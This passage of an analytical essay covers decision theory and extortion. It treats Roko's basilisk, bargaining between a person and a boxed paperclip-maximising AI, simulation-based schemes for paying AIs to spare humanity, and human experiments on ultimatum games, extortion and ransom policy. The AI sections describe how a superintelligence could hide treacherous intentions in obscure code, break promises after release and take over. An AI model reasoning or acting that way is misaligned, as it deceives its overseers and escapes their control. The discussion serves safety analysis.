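She has little control over whether the forecast depends on her policy. Unlike a rock or a dog, she can choose to refuse *because* she expects the choice to affect the forecast, and a simulation that reproduces her reasoning will reflect that choice. But a superintelligence might base its forecast on a crude trait, like the blackmailer who wrote to every English address, or it might already have decided to write to everyone, including those who refuse. In both cases her resolve would not affect which letters she got, and she can't find out whether she is in one of them.

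Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that refuses to pay a blackmailer as acting, in a sense, as though it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or exists only in the blackmailer's prediction. If a superintelligence simulated a woman in enough detail, both she and her simulation might literally be unable to tell which one they were.

That could give even a CDT agent a reason to refuse, provided she cares what happens to the real woman. Refusing prevents the threat if she is the simulation, but brings on the damage if she is real. Suppose she assumes that the other one will pay whatever she does. With the stakes of counterfactual blackmail, refusing saves $100 million in the simulation and costs an extra $50 million in reality, so she should refuse if she puts the chance that she is the simulation above one in three. For the customer files, the figures are $10,000 and $190,000,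 so the chance would have to be above 95%. If the superintelligence predicts her from old emails instead, there may be no simulated woman who could wonder whether she is real.

### Threats that a person only imagines

Some people worry that a future superintelligence will punish everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. They conclude that they should start helping, even though nobody has threatened them. The idea is often called Roko's basilisk, after the LessWrong user who posted a version of it in 2010. There are good reasons to ignore the supposed threat.

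A threat can't work unless its target knows about it. The imagined superintelligence doesn't send her a letter, and she can't simulate it to find out what it wants or what it has committed to do. She has only imagined it, and would imagine it the same way whether or not it ever punished anybody. Once it exists, punishing her would use up resources without making it any more likely to have existed. The threat is therefore empty, much like the ex-employee's before he made his deposit.

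The human in Slepnev's game could reason about UDT in general terms because she knew the rules, the payoffs and something about her opponent's decision theory. Nobody knows these things about a mind that doesn't exist yet. It is just as easy to imagine a superintelligence that punishes people for helping its rival, and helping to create either one makes the other less likely. A person who acts on imagined threats also gives anyone who can predict her a reason to threaten her, which she can avoid by ignoring all such threats.

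People who still find the idea worrying reply that ignorance doesn't make all these possibilities cancel out. A novice can't predict a chess program's next move, but she knows it is more likely to give up a pawn than a queen. Similarly, they say, a superintelligence that punishes people for not helping might be more likely than its opposite, perhaps because more people have thought of it. If so, even a small chance of a terrible punishment seems worth reducing.

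They are right that the probabilities needn't balance exactly. But the novice's expectation comes from the rules of chess, and we have no comparable rules for predicting what an unbuilt mind would demand. How often people discuss a scenario also has very little to do with which AI will eventually exist. Even if one imagined threatener is slightly more likely than another, she has to compare whole policies, as with blackmail letters. A policy of yielding would give her reason to obey other threats too, and she has to count what she would lose by obeying all of them.

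## A person who holds the key to the box

A superintelligence may also need something from a person, most obviously permission to leave the computer it runs on. In 2022, Soares considered a human who keeps a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, in a box. The AI can't affect the outside world until she unlocks the box. She offers to release it if it will give people half the universe afterwards.

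Both sides would gain, since the AI gets no paperclips if the box stays locked. The AI's position resembles the hitchhiker's, and an LDT agent in that position pays the driver. Some people therefore hoped that an AI with the right decision theory would treat its makers well, but Soares answered that such an AI would take the whole universe.

He expects that in reality the AI would outmaneuver her before they agreed on anything. But he argues that the deal fails even assuming it can't.

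### A guess is not enough

An LDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. If somebody fills two boxes with money without trying to predict the agent, it takes both. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock marked "cooperate", it defects, unless it expects to meet many opponents who would punish it for defecting. The hitchhiker had to pay because the driver could read her face and would have left her behind if she weren't going to pay.

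The woman with the key can't read the AI in this way. Suppose she looks through its code, finds much of it obscure, and estimates a 50% chance that it will give her half the universe as agreed. That chance is worth a quarter of the universe to her, which seems better than waiting for a careless lab to release something else, so she unlocks the box. Later, the AI considers whether she would have kept it locked up if it had been going to cheat her. She would have released it anyway, because an AI that planned to cheat would have looked the same to her. Giving her half the universe would therefore halve the AI's paperclips, and being willing to do so didn't help get the box opened.

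In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare her to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and a salesman asks for $8,000. If she can't tell which cars work, buying makes sense only if she thinks more than 80% of them do. But salesmen who notice that she can't tell will bring out the broken ones, so the share of working cars among salesmen in general doesn't apply to the cars she is offered. Needing a car urgently doesn't help her, just as knowing that a reckless competitor is two months from building its own superintelligence doesn't help a lab.

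Even if the AI bound itself, she would still have to distinguish it from an AI that was lying, or that was wrong about what it would do once it was far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. The AI might offer her tools for checking its code, but she would have to take its word that the tools worked.

An honest AI has good reason to make its workings readable, but according to Soares, a dishonest one has even better reason to make them *look* readable. It could include a small, obscure part that the person holding the key would overlook but another superintelligence would notice. It could then keep its agreements with anyone who noticed the part and cheat everyone else, so it could cheat her without losing any other trading partners.

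### How well she has to tell them apart

Soares gives no formula for this, so the arithmetic here is new. Let *h* be the probability that she releases the AI if its policy is to pay, and *t* the probability that she releases it if its policy is to keep everything. She asks for a share *s* of the universe. Assume that the AI values each additional part of the universe equally, gets nothing if it stays in the box, and can't be made to pay once it is out. Assume also that it chooses its policy as an LDT agent would, by comparing what each policy brings. An honest policy is then worth *h*(1 − *s*) to it, and a treacherous one is worth *t*. So it pays only if

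*h*(1 − *s*) > *t*

or, put another way, if *s* is less than 1 − *t*/*h*. The share she can get is limited by how much dishonesty reduces the AI's chance of release.

| She releases it if it is honest | She releases it if it is a traitor | She can ask for anything under |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | nothing |
| 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 90% |

To get half the universe, she has to be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as to release a traitor. To get 1%, she only has to be slightly more likely to release an honest one. Like the fallible blackmailer, she does best to keep her demand modest. Suppose she would release an honest AI with 60% probability and a traitor with 40%. If she asks for half, the AI cheats her and she gets nothing, but if she asks for 30%, it pays.

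Both probabilities are for the same AI, and only its policy on paying differs. Suppose she releases 70% of honest AIs and 30% of traitors, because clumsy traitors give themselves away. If this AI keeps its intentions in a part of its code that she can't interpret, *h* and *t* are equal for it, despite her good record with AIs in general. *t* could even be higher than *h* if a traitor works harder to seem trustworthy.

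Like the CDT hitchhiker, an AI that follows CDT would pay her nothing, even if she could read it perfectly, unless it had bound itself beforehand.

### Rival AIs, and what it would have to deliver

She may not hold the only key. Soares points out that if other labs are close behind with similar systems, the next AI can offer a better deal than hers. Suppose the next AI wants staples, and offers to leave the paperclip maximiser three-quarters of the universe if it turns the human down and lets the staple maximiser come out instead. The two AIs may be able to read each other well enough to rely on this deal, as players do in a program game.

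If staying in the box is worth *b* to the first AI, the limit on her share becomes

*s* < (1 − *b*)(1 − *t*/*h*)

With *b* at three-quarters, she can't get more than a quarter of the universe even if she identifies traitors perfectly. If she has a 60% chance of releasing an honest AI and a 40% chance of releasing a traitor, the most she can get falls from 33% to about 8%.

She also has to say what she wants done with her share, and check that the AI has committed to exactly that. Even if people wanted only diamonds, as Soares imagines, describing them as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern would leave the AI a great deal to fill in, and "a good future" leaves far more. She could give it examples labelled good and bad, but the people labelling them will have mistaken some bad things for good. An AI that learned from the examples might then promise things that people would *call* good,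 rather than things that are good. One critic replied that a superintelligence would know what they had meant. That seems right, but an AI that planned to betray her would know it too, so she still needs to confirm that the AI's commitment refers to what she meant.

Soares concludes that anyone who could check all this could probably build an AI that gave people what they wanted without any bargain. Even if that person did bargain, she wouldn't need to offer half the universe. She could keep the AI in storage until it designed a successor that would use 99.9% of the universe for people and 0.1% for paperclips, and try a different AI if it refused.

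One reader objected that this is the ultimatum game again. The AIs she might create could all follow a policy of refusing less than half, and she can't keep rejecting them if she is under pressure from another lab. Soares's larger conclusion is also less certain than the rest of his argument, and he presents it as a bet. Checking one commitment might be easier than building a whole mind with the right goals, though the commitment must survive every later change the AI makes to itself.

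### Would it spare a billionth?

The table might be a reason to ask for very little. A billionth of the universe would be plenty for everyone now alive, and by the release inequality, the woman with the key would need to favour honest AIs by only slightly more than one part in a billion.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this helps. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* holds that a superintelligence wouldn't give up resources to keep a promise to humans "even in small quantities". Elsewhere, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 4.5 ten-billionths, the same proportion as $77 out of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault owned. Arnault wouldn't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he could afford to.

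Soares goes further and considers a single star system, which is about 10⁻²⁴ of everything an AI from Earth could reach. To refuse even that, the AI would have to be extremely confident that its honesty made no difference to its release. He thinks it could reach that confidence with about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. A scan of the woman's brain might supply this evidence by showing that she never looked at the relevant part of the AI's code.

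One of Soares's critics agrees that decision theory won't get people a large share of the universe, but thinks misaligned AIs are reasonably likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want. The critic complains that Soares devotes much of his argument to the case where people get half the universe. Even on the critic's view, an AI that spared some people in the end might still kill hundreds of millions while taking over.

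Under the release inequality, the critic is right that a small concession requires very little skill from the human. But Soares is also right that her decision must have some connection to the AI's honesty, because if *h* and *t* are exactly equal, even a concession of a trillionth is too much.

However, the inequality applies only to concessions the AI makes because of a bargain. The AI might also spare people because its training left it with some slight concern for them. Soares thinks this is a false hope, but his argument about the box doesn't rule it out. The inequality also assumes that the last star is worth as much to the AI as the first. An AI that mainly wanted to protect its own reward signal might have little use for the last star, and Soares accepts that small concessions would then be easier to get.

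### Insurance paid by the survivors

The woman with the key has nothing more to offer once she has unlocked the box. People in a luckier world might still be able to reward AIs that spare humans elsewhere. If they solved the alignment problem, meaning they built a superintelligence that shares their goals, they could control a large part of the universe and use some of it for the reward.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns this idea into a plan. The survivors run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI, detailed enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. When one takes over, the survivors watch what it does. If it leaves the simulated humans alive and free, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, they give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it can expect at most a computer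 to run on.

An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. If only these gains and losses mattered, it should spare Earth whenever it thought the chance of a simulation was above one in 11. It has to change its code before it becomes intelligent enough to find out which world it is in, because an AI that tries to find out first loses the reward.

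Soares had already rejected weaker schemes of this kind. In one, people use the half of the universe the AI gives them to simulate and reward it. If they return 1% of the universe, the AI gets 51% by cooperating but would keep 100% by refusing. In another, people create many copies of an AI and make the copies suffer if they don't cooperate. This is a threat, and Soares expects an LDT agent to ignore it. Matolcsi avoids the first problem by having people in other worlds provide the reward, and the second by making sure that every simulated AI is better off for having existed.

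Soares's main objection is that there may be too few survivors to pay. It depends on the idea, drawn from quantum mechanics, that random physical events split the world into branches that are all real. Nearly all the branches from here may end the same way, and someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving may only be unsure which way that is. If survival required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors could barely buy a single star for the others with everything they owned. Matolcsi replied that civilizations that diverged from ours 200 years ago could also pay, provided that they were similar enough to think of the same plan.

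Another reader pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too, creating so many in which nobody rewards mercy that a young AI would expect to be in one of them. Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to outbid the survivors, and that some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth.

Leaving people alive could deprive the AI of more than one planet, because it could slow the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one in a hundred million if alien civilizations are also expanding. He thinks the survivors could compensate the AI for this loss. But he doesn't think the plan would stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they helped it take over before a rival did.

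A broader version works like insurance. Civilizations that don't yet know whether they will survive each commit that, if they do, they will give a millionth of their resources to AIs in exchange for sparing the others. If one in a thousand survives, and transaction costs reduce the value of each contribution by a factor of 1,000, each doomed civilization still gets about a trillionth of its universe. Soares compared this to an insurance pool that admits a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. His critic answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten. Soares also worried that similar civilizations might fail together, leaving very few to contribute.

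### Who makes the survivors pay?

The survivors are in the same position as the hitchhiker once she has reached the city. They are already safe, and carrying out the plan would mean giving up planets they could use for something else. Dai raised this problem in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He argued that people can't commit to the plan today, because nothing they do now would bind their descendants, or even themselves, after such a great change. A child might resolve to spend everything he ever earns on comic books, but as an adult he would ignore the resolution.

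Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Dai doubted that the comparison holds for people who control a universe's resources. Someone with a fortune today soon runs out of useful things to buy, so a tiny fraction of it means little to him. People who wanted to create as many good lives as possible would never run out of uses for planets, so giving up ten would always mean losing all the lives those ten could support.

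Matolcsi admits that people who care only about the total amount of good in the world should reject the trade, since it gives up ten planets to save one. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he worries that once they are safe he will stop feeling this way. He describes his commitment as his present self yelling at his future self.

UDT would solve this if the survivors followed it from their present beliefs and values, because the policy of paying looks good to people who don't yet know whether they will survive. Soares thinks competent survivors might pay without having committed to it, because they would see that their policy affects other branches. But he expects them to have better ways of spending money on insurance than rescuing strangers like us. An AI that has just taken over can't know who is right. One reader suggested that it would give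 even odds that the survivors pay, and with ten planets on offer for one, that may be enough for it to take the deal.

Another commenter warned against making stronger commitments than necessary. Matolcsi agreed that he shouldn't make an unconditional promise, since people may not work out how to handle blackmail in trades of this kind. By the test for threats, an AI that would use Earth for paperclips anyway isn't threatening anybody when it accepts payment to leave people alone. But if it endangered people only because it expected someone to pay for their safety, it would be taking hostages. The survivors would need to distinguish between these two cases.

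### Sparing people for profit

All these proposals involve an agreement, even if the two sides never meet. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what a superintelligence would do if it didn't care about people at all but wanted something they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips.

If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish, they may still be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. And if they can't leave, the AI has what economists call an encompassing interest in them, because it loses future zinc if it ruins them. Suppose it can take everything now, worth *S*, and then only a smaller amount *s* in each later period because people have little left to work with. Alternatively, it can tax them and get *T* in every period. If it values the next period's gains at a fraction δ of this period's,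 it prefers to tax them when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

For example, if theft brings 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxes always bring 40, the AI taxes people when δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it doesn't age and can keep backups. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

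This kind of restraint is possible even if no one can read the AI's mind, but only if people are the best available source of zinc. If the AI could replace them with machines that produce 60 per period from the same land, it would do better to clear the land than to tax the people at 40. The more patient it was, the more willing it would be to pay for the machines.

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. A superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both parties will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car was invented, but many were no longer worth what they cost to feed. His objection seems decisive for an AI that can build cheap machines, but Thompson's model may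 describe an earlier period when the AI still needs human workers.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take the zinc. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves until it pays in advance for more. A patient enough AI pays, and they deliver. Here the AI has to go first and trust the people, which a superintelligence is well placed to do if it can predict them. In the box case, the woman with the key had to go first without being able to predict the AI.

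### Deals with weaker AIs

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that weaker AIs may keep their word in a deal, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. They warn that this wouldn't bind a much more intelligent successor.

Some proposals therefore focus on AIs about as capable as humans. These AIs could do useful safety work but would probably fail if they tried to take over. People would promise such an AI a share of the future in return for its help. The AI has more reason to accept if it thinks a takeover is unlikely to succeed, trusts people to keep their promise, and has little use for resources beyond a certain amount.

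Suppose the AI thinks that an attempted takeover has a 1% chance of succeeding and would gain it nothing if it failed, and that there is a 50% chance people would keep their promise. If it values all resources equally, people have to offer it more than 2% of the universe. If the value it gets grows only with the square root of its share, anything above 0.04% is enough.

Matolcsi would also reward an AI that could have schemed against its developers but instead let them train it to share human goals. Training might erase its original goals, so people would save a copy from before the training and later revive and reward that copy.

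In all these deals the AI does its part first, so people have to be trustworthy, and they haven't always been. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if a user promised it $2,000, and some users made the promise with no intention of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this wrong even though they think ChatGPT probably isn't conscious. Breaking promises may also mean that people have to offer more in later deals. If the AI in the example thought that people would keep their promise only 5% of the time, they would have to offer it more than 20% of the universe instead of 2%.

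## Low offers and ransom demands: what people and institutions do

Experimenters observed people turning down unfair offers 27 years before Dai described an updateless agent, and families, insurers and governments have dealt with ransom demands for much longer. Hardly any of these people had heard of decision theory, so something else had to hold them to a refusal once it meant a loss, such as anger, a reputation, a law or a hired negotiator.

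### What responders turn down

In 1982 the economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published an ultimatum experiment in which 21 proposers each divided 4 or 10 German marks. As Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of them offered half. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32%. Responders refused five of those 21 offers, although refusing left them with nothing.

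Later experimenters ran the game in many other places. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an economics textbook, compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States. The table shows the share of each group that accepted each offer and, according to the formula for probabilistic acceptance, the highest acceptance rate at which a low offer would be no more profitable than an even split. The last two columns show what a proposer would get on average, as a share of the money.

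| Offer | Farmers who accept | Students who accept | Highest safe rate | Proposer's average with farmers | Proposer's average with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 60% | 55.6% | 0% | 54% |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | 62.5% | 8% | 52% |
| 30% | 52% | 85% | 71.4% | 36% | 59.5% |
| 40% | 96% | 90% | 83.3% | 58% | 54% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

(The textbook's prose gives slightly different figures in places, such as 89% for farmers offered 40%, but the best offers stay the same.)

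A proposer who cares only about money should offer the farmers 40% and the students 30%. Those were also the most common offers in each group, so the proposers may have known what their neighbours would accept. The farmers' refusals earned them better offers, but refusals cost everyone money. By the textbook's rounded figures, they destroyed about a third of the money at stake among the farmers and slightly more among the students. A fifth of the students had offered nothing.

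The students come close to Yudkowsky's schedule. They accept offers of 10% and 20% only a few percentage points more often than is safe. They accept 30% too often, which is why that offer earns the proposer the most. The farmers reject offers of 30% and below much more often than the schedule requires, and accept 40% too often.

The responders in these experiments didn't need to randomize. Most responders refuse every offer below some threshold and accept every offer above it. But thresholds differ from person to person, so a proposer who meets a stranger faces some probability of refusal. This partly answers the complaint that people can't prove they are randomizing, because varied thresholds have the same effect on a proposer who can't tell responders apart.

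A proposer who could read each student's threshold and offered exactly that, in steps of 10%, would do much better. He would offer 10% to six in ten students and an even split to only one in ten. Nobody would refuse, and he would keep 80% on average, compared with 59.5% if he made everyone his best single offer, 30%. The students' own average would fall from 25.5% to 20%, though the firmest tenth would get half instead of refusing 30% and getting nothing. Being easy to read therefore helps people with high thresholds and hurts those with low ones. Against the farmers, the same ability would raise the proposer's average only from 58% to 66%.

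The experiments also show that, in practice, the fair point often comes from custom. Rural Missourians refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers did, and almost every proposer there offered half. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift creates a debt that is hard to repay. Yudkowsky had to assume a "magical" solution from which both sides could learn what is fair. People within a community can often rely on custom instead, but a stranger may bring a different custom.

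Refusal also works less well when someone else might accept. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, a proposer made one offer to two responders and got his share if either of them took it. The average accepted offer was 26%, compared with 43% with only one responder. A responder who refuses may lose her own share while the proposer still gets his, so even people who care about fairness accept low offers more readily.

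### Anger as a commitment

If responders refuse in order to punish the proposer or even out the payoffs, they should stop when refusing no longer reduces his payoff. Yamagishi and colleagues tested this in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009) with an "impunity game", in which a responder who refuses loses her own money but the proposer keeps his. Between 30% and 40% of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. About as many refused when the proposer would never learn of it.

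Yamagishi and colleagues take this as evidence that emotions work as a commitment device. Anger makes people disregard the immediate consequences of their actions, so they behave consistently and earn a reputation for it. Reputation also seems to matter separately, since *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) found that people refused more often in public than in private.

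Others think responders refuse because refusing gets them something they want, such as a fairer outcome or punishment for bad behaviour. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* supports this view, and points out that the two accounts disagree about whether refusing is rational. The preference account has trouble explaining refusals in the impunity game, where refusing makes the outcome more unequal and the proposer loses nothing.

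These refusals also count against the idea that anger implements updateless decision theory (UDT). In an impunity game, a refusal costs the proposer nothing, so even one who could predict it perfectly would have no selfish reason to offer more. UDT would therefore recommend taking the money, but the people who refused gave it up for a policy that couldn't protect them from low offers.

People also don't seem to have one general disposition that covers both promises and threats. An agent who follows UDT pays the driver who rescued her and refuses the blackmailer for the same reason. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) compared people's behavior in that game with their behavior in three others, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, in which a player can repay someone who relied on her. People who refused unfair offers were no more likely than others to cooperate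 or to repay trust. Their answers afterwards suggested that they had refused so as not to be treated as inferiors. So a proposer can't predict whether someone will cooperate or keep a promise from whether she refuses bad deals, or the reverse.

Anger can also fade once people express it. In one experiment, fewer responders refused unfair offers when they could send the proposer a message saying how they felt. An extorter's target may likewise be more willing to pay if she can first tell him how angry she is.

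### Why a costly habit might survive

Refusing an offer of one euro out of ten costs the responder one euro. If refusing had no other effect, natural selection should have removed the habit. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compares several explanations for why it didn't.

One explanation is noise. A responder who wrongly refuses one euro loses only that euro, while a proposer who offers one euro when two would have been enough loses the eight they would have kept. Selection acts weakly on the responder's small mistakes, so some of them persist, and proposers raise their offers to be safe. But in such models, the lowest thresholds should be the most common. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled the results of eight studies and found more people with thresholds between 25% and 50% of the money than with thresholds below 25%. They conclude that refusing must also bring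 some benefit.

In their preferred model, a high threshold helps because proposers can detect it. Each simulated individual has a threshold, an offer she makes to strangers, and a maximum she will offer when she knows the other side's threshold. If nobody can detect thresholds, selection pushes them towards zero. If proposers sometimes detect them, people with high thresholds get better offers, and the average threshold rises. Detection needn't be frequent or accurate. Once enough responders have high thresholds, a selfish proposer does best to make a decent offer even to someone he knows nothing about. If proposers always know the threshold, responders can demand nearly everything, as the woman who wrote 9 did against the agent that simulated her.

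This is close to what UDT recommends, although nobody in the model reasons about policies. Selection favors dispositions that do well across all the encounters people have, including the offers they get because of what others expect them to do. A person who inherits the resulting temper has a policy that worked for her ancestors but may not work against an opponent unlike any they met.

People with high thresholds also want others to know about them, while people with low ones would rather keep them quiet. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite evidence that people can use cues to predict, with some success, who will refuse, even without knowing anyone's reputation. That is accurate enough to sustain the habit of refusing in a population, but far below the 95% or more that the owner of the customer files would need for refusing to be her best policy.

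### Sixty rounds against an extortionate program

People who play a game only once can't gain later from disciplining the other side, as Milinski notes in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, but people who play repeatedly can. For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students in Germany each play 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or what they were playing against. In each round, each side got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one side defected, it got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

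Some of the programs used a type of extortionate strategy that the scientists Press and Dyson had discovered. The harshest version defected in the first round. After that, it always defected if the student had defected in the previous round. If the student had cooperated, the program cooperated 69% of the time when it had cooperated too, and 54% of the time when it had defected. The student's best reply is to cooperate in every round, but for every cent the program earns above the 10 cents each player gets for mutual defection, the student gains only a third of a cent.

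The program makes no explicit threat. Its behaviour rewards a student who gives in and costs her money when she doesn't, while the program takes most of the gain. The generous programs offered a similar incentive to cooperate but let the student come out ahead.

| Program | It earned per round | The student earned per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 20.8 cents | 16.5 cents |
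| Mildly generous | 23.5 cents | 26.0 cents |
| Strongly generous | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against but less than the generous programs did, because students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. During the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of all participants said afterwards that wanting equality had affected their choices.

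An extorter who could learn from the students' punishment would become generous. These programs couldn't learn, so punishing them could not change their behavior. UDT would recommend punishing them only if the students' refusals could affect how somebody chose such programs.

### What changes when people know it is a machine

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 students. This time, some students knew they were playing against a computer, and some played 500 rounds instead of 60.

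Students who knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds gave in to the extortionate program, cooperating in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round, against 2.26 for the generous program. Over the last 60 rounds it averaged 3.13, more than the 3 it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. Among students who played 500 rounds without knowing they faced a computer, the generous program still scored higher than the extortionate one.

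Giving in made financial sense for these students. A person who cooperated every time could expect a payoff of about 1.9 a round, nearly twice the payoff for mutual defection. In the German experiment that was worth about 19 cents, so the students there who earned 12.8 cents a round gave up roughly a third of what they could have earned.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. In the analogy of the rock marked "$9", the students who knew they were playing a computer treated the program as a natural rock and yielded. That is reasonable if nobody chose the program to take advantage of people who yield. But an AI that bargains for a company is more like a rock that somebody sent, and a superintelligence could adapt its demands to what people accept. If people don't get angry with machines, they lose the one commitment they would otherwise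 have had without effort. The experiment is only weak evidence about this, since a simple program played students for small sums and couldn't talk, plead or frighten anybody.

### When resistance fails

Human extorters are sometimes harder to discipline than the theory of repeated games suggests. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could earn a €10 bonus by being more competitive. Those who behaved like extorters earned less from the game itself than generous players, because their partners defected in return. Yet they didn't become more cooperative as the game went on, because the bonus more than made up for the loss. A target's refusals have little effect on an extorter whose main reward comes from elsewhere, such as a criminal who wants to impress his gang.

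People resist extortion even less when power is unequal. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found that powerful players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents a round on average, while those who didn't earned 22.1. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other partners, yet they cooperated no less.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the victim has no better reply than to accept it. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse. Stubbornness seems to protect people fairly well against equals who want to keep dealing with them, but much less against someone who doesn't need them.

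### A family with a ransom demand

Most of the conditions that make refusal work in these experiments are missing in a kidnapping. The family has probably never dealt with the kidnapper before and hopes never to do so again. He may know how rich they are, but he has almost no way of knowing how they would respond to a demand. Refusing also puts someone else's life at risk.

Suppose a kidnapper demands $200,000. The kidnapping itself does harm that the family values at $1 million, whether or not they pay. If they refuse, the hostage's chance of dying rises by 30 percentage points, and they would give up $10 million to prevent the death. A family that pays loses $1.2 million, and a family that refuses loses $4 million on average. By the rule for blackmail letters, refusing is the better policy only if families who pay suffer more than 3.3 times as many kidnappings as families who refuse. If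 kidnappers can't tell the two kinds of family apart, they target both equally often, and even UDT recommends paying.

Refusing to pay can still save money for families as a group. Each refusal costs the family an extra $2.8 million, but if it discourages kidnappers enough to prevent three kidnappings of other families, each of whom would have paid, it saves those families $3.6 million. Everyone might then want a general policy of refusal, even though each family that receives a demand has good reason to break it.

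A law can hold families to a policy of not paying ransoms even if they don't believe in it. Under an Italian law of 1991, magistrates freeze the assets of a hostage's close relatives to stop them from raising a ransom. This works like the contract that made the owner of the customer files forfeit $300,000 if she ever paid, except that the state imposes the commitment on the family. The law is public, so kidnappers can know about it without knowing anything about the family.

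It is harder to say how much such laws reduce kidnapping. Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy, but it had been declining for years before the law. A ban also gives families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police and borrow the ransom from friends, which makes the official figures fall even if the number of kidnappings doesn't.

It is hard to tell whether refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnapping by comparing governments that refuse with governments that pay. Payments are often secret. Kidnappers may not learn a hostage's nationality until they have him, so a government's refusal may affect what happens to him more than whether he is captured. Some groups also want hostages for publicity, and refusing to pay does not remove that motive. A lower rate of kidnapping among citizens of a refusing country would support its policy only if they were otherwise as exposed to kidnapping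 as citizens of countries that pay.

Governments also find it hard to stop grieving families from paying ransoms. The United States has long refused to make concessions to hostage-takers, yet President Obama said in 2015 that no family of an American hostage had ever been prosecuted for paying. That leniency is humane, but a kidnapper who knows about it has little reason to expect a family to refuse just because the government does.

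A company that sends staff to dangerous places can buy kidnap insurance, which usually comes with an experienced negotiator. Unlike a frightened family, the insurer has a reason to bargain slowly, because it expects to deal with more kidnappings in the same region and a quick, generous payment would cost it money later. Insurers also normally require customers to keep the policy secret, because a kidnapper who knew about it would realize the customer could afford more and would ask for it. Secrecy would defeat a policy of refusing to pay, which can deter only kidnappers who know about it.

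One risk of delegation is that people may pick someone too tough. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, groups elected representatives to share out the cost of avoiding a common loss. They tended to vote for people who pursued their own group's success at the expense of the whole community. The paper's explanation is that voters want someone steadfast who will make the other representatives cover the shortfall. If two groups both choose this way, they are back in a game of Chicken.

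### A company with locked files

Criminals who use ransomware break into an organization's computers, encrypt the files and sell the key. Many also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, as the ex-employee did. They can attack thousands of targets at little cost, and they often don't know whose computers they are attacking until they are inside. A company's private resolve not to pay therefore does very little to deter them.

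Some governments have banned whole classes of victim from paying ransoms, or proposed to. In 2021 North Carolina barred its public agencies from paying, and in 2025 the British government proposed a similar ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Such a ban deters attackers only if they know whom it covers. If they can tell a public hospital from a private clinic, they may leave the hospital alone and attack the clinic. If they can't, the hospital is attacked as often as before and can no longer pay.

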